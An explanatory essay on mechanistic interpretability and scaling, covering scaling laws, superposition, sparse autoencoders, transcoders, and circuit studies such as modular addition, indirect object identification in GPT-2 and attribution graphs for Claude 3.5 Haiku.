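# Can understanding of neural networks' internal algorithms keep pace with scaling?

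## What scaling is and what it means to explain a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers by running the network on examples and repeatedly adjusting each number slightly to improve the output. Scaling means raising a network's performance by training it with more parameters, data and computing power. It works even when nobody knows what the network has learned to do internally. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out the algorithm a trained network runs by examining its internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warns that it may widen as models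 grow. Whether it must widen is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what counts as growth and what counts as an explanation.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To write a paragraph, software repeatedly uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

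Inside the network, each token begins as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and every number that the network computes along the way is an activation. If h stands for the residual stream, and one leaves out a rescaling step as Barez and colleagues do, a layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

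h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention carries information from one token's position to another's. It computes a "query" vector for each token and a "key" vector for each token before that one. The better the query matches a key, the more of that earlier token's content moves to the current position. In "Maria put down the cup because she was tired", attention can bring information about "Maria" to the position of "she".

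The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The classic function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number in the longer list, after the function is applied, is the activation of one neuron. So a neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a threshold to it.

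Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation on any input, or change one partway through a run and see what happens. These measurements don't by themselves explain why the arithmetic gives the answers it does. Training doesn't supply an explanation either, because it scores only the output, so two sets of weights that make identical predictions get the same score however differently they work. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, addition that wraps round as on a clock face. The network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers understood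 this only in retrospect.

### The scaling law

The effect of scaling on performance is much more orderly than the workings underneath. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of error. It is the average, over the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to training runs. Training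 takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt much of the data from a published figure and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues had used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those into the corrected formula:

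L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

That corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.9 per cent for the correct next token. Making both N and D ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute. The two penalties then shrink to 0.0366 and 0.0324, the loss falls to 1.886, and the typical probability rises to 15.2 per cent.

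Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability, so a drop of 0.088 from a hundredfold increase in compute may matter more than it looks. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about as much compute as Chinchilla. The same formula gives it a loss of 2.000, only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla clearly outperformed it across a wide range of tests.

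Forecasts far beyond the fitted runs are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt, and looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well as a standard fit. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 when extended to 300 times the largest run. The hundredfold step above shows how the formula behaves and is not a measurement.

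*Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. This means compute has doubled every 5.2 months and increased about 10,000-fold in all.

A model can use more training compute without having more parameters. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, although it has only about a ninth as many parameters. "A larger model" may therefore mean one with more weights to examine or one with more training per weight, and I see nothing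 in the 6ND rule to suggest that these are equally hard to explain.

### Three things an explanation can be

The scaling law lets a developer forecast a network's loss before training it, without knowing what algorithm the network will run. It is not fully settled what finding that algorithm would require, because "explaining" a network can mean at least three different things. Suppose a model completes "17 + 25 =" with "42".

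A researcher might describe what a component responds to, for example by reporting that a certain neuron is active whenever a number ending in 7 appears. The usual evidence is a collection of inputs that strongly activate the neuron, but these inputs don't show whether the rest of the network uses it.

A researcher might instead trace what caused this one answer. Perhaps the neuron for "ends in 7" and another for "ends in 5" together raised the probability of answers ending in 2, and switching them off changes the output. That would be causal evidence about only a single prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, most current tracing methods explain one token at a time, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise.

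The hardest kind of explanation states the algorithm, meaning the procedure the network follows to add any two numbers, including those whose sum it will get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" from "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Much published work falls between the two. Researchers pick a set of prompts that exercise one skill and look for the smallest group of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. Finding such a group is evidence about the algorithm, but the model may use other components on prompts outside the set.

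The distinction matters most when someone wants a guarantee. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but showing that it lacks one, or that it will behave well on untested inputs, requires knowing something close to its algorithm, not just a long list of neuron descriptions.

### Features, circuits and superposition

All these kinds of explanation need to refer to parts, such as features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as the neurons and attention heads that produce the final digit of a sum.

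"Feature" is the less clearly defined of the two terms. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts any property that people can understand, which excludes properties that a network has learned but people have not discovered. The third, which they adopt as a working definition, counts any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular and do not insist on it.

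Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things rather than to one feature. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* cites an example from earlier research, a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons exist because the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving these features overlapping directions.

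Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

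An idealised pentagon shows how this can work. Two neurons carry five features, each with a direction of length 1, at 72 degrees from its neighbours. To read a feature back, we multiply each neuron's activation by the feature's matching coordinate and add the two products. A filter then subtracts 0.309 and replaces any negative result with zero. The last two columns give each reading before and after the filter.

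| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Only French active | French and recipe active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.19 → 0 |
| Legal citation | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 → 0 | 0.62 → 0.31 |
| Recipe | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 → 0 | 0.19 → 0 |
| Chess move | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |
| Weather report | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |

With French alone, the overlap produces false readings of 0.31 for two other features. The filter removes them and leaves French somewhat weakened. The scheme fails on a French recipe because the two features' directions add up to a point exactly along "legal citation". The read-out therefore shows a citation that is not there and misses both features that are. Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way, while the other five, which are neighbours such as French and legal citation, are read correctly together.

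How much harm this does depends on how often features are active together. If each of five features is active independently on a tenth of inputs, two or more occur together about 8 per cent of the time. If each is active on one input in a hundred, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent, and the benefit of storing all five in two dimensions far outweighs the harm. The trade-off is much better in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) defines the favourable regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

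Sharing neurons among features makes a network harder to interpret. Neuron 1 has a positive activation for French, legal citations and weather reports, so an activation of 0.31 could mean a citation, a weather report or a faint trace of French. Telling them apart requires the second neuron's activation. In a real layer, a feature may be spread over many neurons, and researchers don't know the features' directions in advance. They try to recover them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

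Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this applies to real networks, and superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it because, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, features can be at right angles to one another and still not line up with individual neurons.

### Three measures of keeping pace

Coverage is the share of a model's computation that an explanation accounts for. It is hard to measure because it is unclear what total to divide by. Researchers can count the components they have described, the prompts on which a causal trace succeeds, or the performance that remains when only the explained parts run. Features are hard to count while their definition is unsettled. Performance can mislead because, under the scaling law, a large difference in compute can produce only a small difference in loss.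 In the worked example, two models a hundredfold apart in compute differed in loss by less than 0.09. An explanation that reproduces nearly all of a model's performance may therefore still omit most of what the model gained from the extra training.

The second measure is the cost of explaining a model divided by the cost of training it. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of explanation grows as training compute raised to some power g. If compute grew 10,000-fold, g = 0.75 would make explanation 1,000 times more expensive, and its ratio to training cost would fall tenfold. With g = 1.25, explanation would become 100,000 times more expensive and the ratio would rise tenfold. The cost of explanation also includes researchers' time, which Barez and colleagues list beside compute among the costs of mechanistic work, and a laboratory cannot multiply its researchers by five every year.

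Delay is the time between a model's appearance and a usable understanding of it. Whether an understanding is usable depends on its purpose. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of mechanisms that lets people predict a network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a two-year delay means the newest model was trained with 25 times as much compute as the newest one anybody understands. That multiple would shrink if growth slowed, which may happen soon. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

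## How an algorithm is recovered from a trained network

Researchers recover an algorithm by dividing a network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and then testing the proposal. Sharkey and colleagues call these steps decomposition, description and validation, and note that reverse-engineering an engine or software takes the same steps. If a test fails, either the parts or the description must change. The main methods differ most in their choice of parts. In a tiny network that does only one task, researchers have worked directly with weights and neurons. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they used attention heads. For larger models, they now usually first train a second network to find features, which they use as the parts.

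### Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and, going by the size of its matrices, about 227,000 parameters. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The network had evidently learned a general method, which Nanda and colleagues identified.

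The method treats each number as a rotation of a wheel that turns by a fixed angle, w_k = 2πk/113, for every unit. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns the wheel makes in 113 units. Because 113 units always bring the wheel back to its starting point, 130 and 17 leave it in the same position, so the method needs no separate step to wrap numbers around at 113.

Write α for the angle w_k a, through which the number a turns the wheel, and β for w_k b. The embedding, which converts each input token into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of both angles. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two standard identities:

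cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Every candidate answer c has an angle of its own, γ = w_k c. For each candidate, the output weights compute

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

and add up the results for several frequencies. The total is the candidate's logit, the score that a network turns into a probability. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens at every frequency only if c is the right answer.

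The network in the main experiment uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, one unit turns the wheel by 44.6 degrees. The number 70 leaves it at 242.1 degrees and 60 leaves it at 156.1 degrees, ignoring full turns. Their cosines are −0.4676 and −0.9143, and their sines are −0.8840 and 0.4050. The identities give

cos = (−0.4676)(−0.9143) − (−0.8840)(0.4050) = 0.786

sin = (−0.8840)(−0.9143) + (−0.4676)(0.4050) = 0.619

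These correspond to an angle of 38.2 degrees, the wheel's position after turning 17 units, so candidate 17 scores 1. Candidate 25 scores 0.998 because eight more units turn the wheel through almost one full rotation. The other frequencies separate the two candidates, as shown in the table, which weights all five frequencies equally for simplicity.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
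|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. In a Fourier transform of the embedding, only six frequencies had non-negligible magnitude, and later parts of the network used five of them. These patterns were suggestive but did not show that the network depended on them. To test that, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the model's performance changes.

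Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. The team also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. When they deleted the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines of a + b, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

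Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track progress during training that the ordinary loss didn't show. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage using only the five frequencies. That score began improving after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before performance on unseen pairs did. The general method had been developing alongside the memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs jumped when training removed those answers.

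The work took little computing by the standards of language models but substantial human effort, and Nanda and colleagues say that automated methods seem necessary for larger models. Their formulas are approximations that fit 79 neurons less well than the rest. The account held up for other depths and other primes, but it does not cover every network that can do the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a different method, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from this trigonometric "clock" method, and notes that one network can use several methods in parallel. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a quite different system, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

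### Ablation and patching in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 120 million parameters. It predicts text of every kind, so there is no single algorithm to look for. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one narrow skill, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

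Setting an attention head's output to zero is a crude way to ablate it, because the head may never normally produce zero and later parts of the network may rely on its average output. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, so they instead replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This mean ablation removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name belongs in the gap.

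Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Here, a researcher runs the model on "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to" and saves the output of one head, then runs the original sentence with that output in place of the head's own. If the preference for "Mary" falls, it depended on information the head was carrying. A head can influence the answer directly or through later heads, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a refinement that changes a head's output only along a chosen route. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for earlier heads that fed into them, and kept working backwards.

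Wang and colleagues traced the computation to three heads, which they named name movers. From the last position in the sentence, these heads attend to earlier names and copy them. On average, they place 59 per cent of their attention on the correct name. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

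Four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) steer the name movers away from "John". They attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' query vectors so that the name movers attend less to both occurrences. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name and its position, and position has the larger effect. They get the position from duplicate token heads, which link the second "John" to the first, and from induction heads, which use previous token heads to detect the same repetition in another way. Together, the heads find the names, exclude the repeated one and output the other.

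The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which don't obviously fit this procedure. One class consists of two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. The other consists of eight backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because these backups took over. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Redundancy weakens ablation as a test, because a small loss of performance may mean that a component does little or that something else has replaced it.

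When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the remaining heads kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were random or made up one whole class, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. The model was therefore using something that the circuit left out.

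Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They tested this by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, this happened 0.4 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

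Patching takes one run of the model per change, which is little compute for a model of this size. Most of the effort went into guessing what each group of heads does and designing a separate experiment to check each guess. Other researchers have since automated the search for important components. The earliest automated version needs a run for every step, and faster versions use gradients to estimate what each patch would do (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). People still have to interpret the components these tools find. The tools may also merge things that should stay separate, because existing methods assume that a circuit is the same at every token position (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*).

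The largest gap in the account is the role of the MLPs. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the skill, and Wang and colleagues did not establish why. Researchers still use the task as a test case, partly because they can compare newer methods with earlier work on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to the same model and kind of sentence.

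### What a sparse autoencoder does

Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, like neurons, can respond to several unrelated things, which makes both awkward parts to work with. If superposition is the cause, the useful parts are directions in activation space, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to find them.

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one place. They then train the autoencoder to reproduce x after converting it into a much longer list of numbers, z:

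z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The encoder weights W_enc determine how active each feature is, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts these weights, along with the constants b_enc and b_dec, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, with a strength λ that researchers choose. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

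The pentagon described earlier, with five features in two neurons, shows what the penalty does. When only "French text" is active, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). An autoencoder that has learned the five correct directions can reproduce this exactly by setting "French text" to 1, which gives a penalty of λ. It can also reproduce it exactly by setting "legal citation" and "weather report" to 1.62 each, because their second coordinates cancel, but the penalty is then 3.24λ. The penalty therefore favours the correct solution, in which only "French text" is active.

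The penalty also introduces errors. It lowers every activation slightly, so with λ at 0.1, the best value for "French text" is 0.95. It also favors the wrong feature for the French recipe. The neuron activations there are (0.19, 0.59), which "legal citation" can reproduce alone at 0.62. The true pair, "French text" and "recipe" at 1 each, incurs a penalty more than three times as large. A sparse description is a good guide to what the network represents only if few features are active at a time, which is also the condition under which superposition works well.

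The underlying mathematics is much older than language models, and Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of work on sparse coding. Anthropic's research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists an autoencoder for a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and one for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, in May 2024. Training the autoencoder requires computing power but no supervision. Its features are unlabeled, so a person or another AI system has to read passages where each one is active and guess what it represents.

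### What a transcoder changes

A list of features describes what a network represents at one point, but not how the network uses those features to compute the features at the next point. An MLP lies between the two points, and tracing a link through it may mean following a very large number of neurons, each with its own threshold.

In a hypothetical example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some feature after it. This result holds for the sentence tested, but English surnames might also activate the second feature, and Polish surnames might not activate it in other sentences. The strength of the link varies between sentences because the input affects which neurons exceed their thresholds.

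Their solution keeps the two equations of the autoencoder and changes what it has to match. If x is the input to an MLP and TC(x) is the output of the second network, training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The autoencoder's target was its own input. The transcoder's target is the output that the MLP produces from that input, so it has to imitate the computation. Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, an earlier feature i contributes the following amount to a later feature j at the same token:

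z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Here d_i is the direction that feature i writes, and e_j is the direction that feature j reads. The product in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, while the activation of feature i varies with the text. If the product is 0.8 and feature i has an activation of 3, then i adds 2.4 to the total that must exceed j's threshold for j to activate. If i is inactive, it adds nothing. Links that pass through attention heads also depend on where those heads attend.

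The weights alone can sometimes show what a feature responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the reading direction of one early feature in GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. They found this without looking at any text that activated the feature.

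Using transcoders instead of autoencoders does not seem to make features harder to interpret. In a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. The largest model they tried had 1.4 billion parameters. Transcoders have since grown, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each and train on up to billions of tokens.

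### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, diagrams showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones, which makes explanations shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder gathered them into features in the first layer. If the original model does work through such a chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

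Replacing the original model's MLP neurons with the transcoder's features produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues use this model to draw the graph for a particular prompt.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and how much the model rescales each vector. They hold these values fixed.
2. They put the transcoder features in place of the MLPs. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add the missing amount back as an "error node". The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
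3. They calculate the strength of every link as A = a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the weight of its connection to the target. With attention fixed, these links simply add up to the total that the target compares with its threshold.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and links with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.
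5. They label the remaining features by hand and group those that play the same role.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph implies.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, and the original may have reached the same answer in another way.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

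Ameisen and colleagues applied this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, with a transcoder of up to 30 million features. One of their prompts was "calc: 36+59=", which the model completes correctly with 95.

The graph contains several parallel paths. Some track the sum's approximate size. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. Another path tracks the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates "the sum ends in 5". If the approximate paths narrow the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, the last digit leaves only 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

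The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for having such entries. Before the threshold, a feature's total is just the sum of what each number contributes. Write it as f(a) + g(b). Then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. Neither of those pairs sums to 5, so no feature can pick out "the sum is 5" from the two numbers in a single step, and the table entries provide the intermediate step.

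Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature in the original model disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These two results support the graph's account of which part of the answer would change, but not much more.

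Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same table entry active in text unrelated to arithmetic. The text was a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows one component doing the same job in two very different settings, which is more than an explanation of one answer.

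Asking the model for its method would have been misleading. When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for that sum had the same parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

These features may not be the only good way to divide up the computation. Ameisen and colleagues discuss concurrent work that describes addition in language models in terms of rotations, much like the clock method in the one-layer network. They see their own features as high- and low-precision versions of that method, and say their description is not guaranteed to be the simplest.

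### Two steps to Austin, and a rhyme chosen early

Lindsey and colleagues used other graphs to investigate questions they could not answer from the model's output alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. They found both mechanisms. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". Another goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

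The researchers tested the first path by replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, while the model processed the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". If the intermediate step had played no part, the swap should not have changed the answer. Some other swaps needed much stronger activations than the model would normally produce, particularly when the replacement was not a US state, so a successful swap does not always mean that the model normally uses the features in exactly that way.

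In the poetry case, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to end the line with "habit". When they inserted features for an arbitrary word at the break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for rhyme words at the line break in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

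### What the graphs leave out, and what they cost

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Much of the difficulty comes from attention. The graph treats where each head attends as fixed, so it can show what information moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located that word. The model probably used induction heads, which researchers had understood years earlier. The GPT-2 circuit had nearly the opposite limitation, since it explained attention but left out the MLPs. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method for explaining attention in terms of features and adding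 the result to the graphs.

Error nodes cause another kind of failure because they influence the rest of the graph but are themselves unexplained. On a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the model's refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default. If a model answers a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, the graph will omit those features unless a researcher thinks to include them.

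Even a graph with few errors may describe the wrong mechanism, because a transcoder is trained to match outputs. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and the replacement model, then compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of influence in a graph are therefore more suspect than short ones.

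Training the transcoder takes nearly all of the computing, and it can then be reused for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, Google's open model with 2 billion parameters, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 hours on one H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3,844 hours. The larger run uses 18 times as much computing for a model 4.5 times the size, though it also has two and a half times as many features and three times as much training text. Other groups no longer have to write the software themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws the graphs for popular open models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five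 organisations.

People still have to read the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes when the method works, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features but found no method that covered all their cases. Feature labels can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which exposed numerous mistakes in labels they had based on text examples. For instance, they had labeled the table entry for 6 and 9 as the feature for sums that end in 5.

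## The view that explanation should come before further scaling

Attribution graphs did not satisfactorily explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled most prompts, and developers have since trained far more capable models. Some researchers and executives conclude that people should learn how present systems work before building or releasing stronger ones. They disagree considerably about how much of that building and releasing should be delayed.

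The best-known case for the view is Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which trains the kind of systems his warning concerns.

### The argument from unexplained systems

A programmer wrote the function that lets customers tip in a food-delivery app, but nobody wrote the part of a language model that summarises a financial document. Amodei borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first people to study networks' internals systematically, who says AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, but not the structure that results. Because nobody designed that structure, developers can't consult a design to find out what a model might do.

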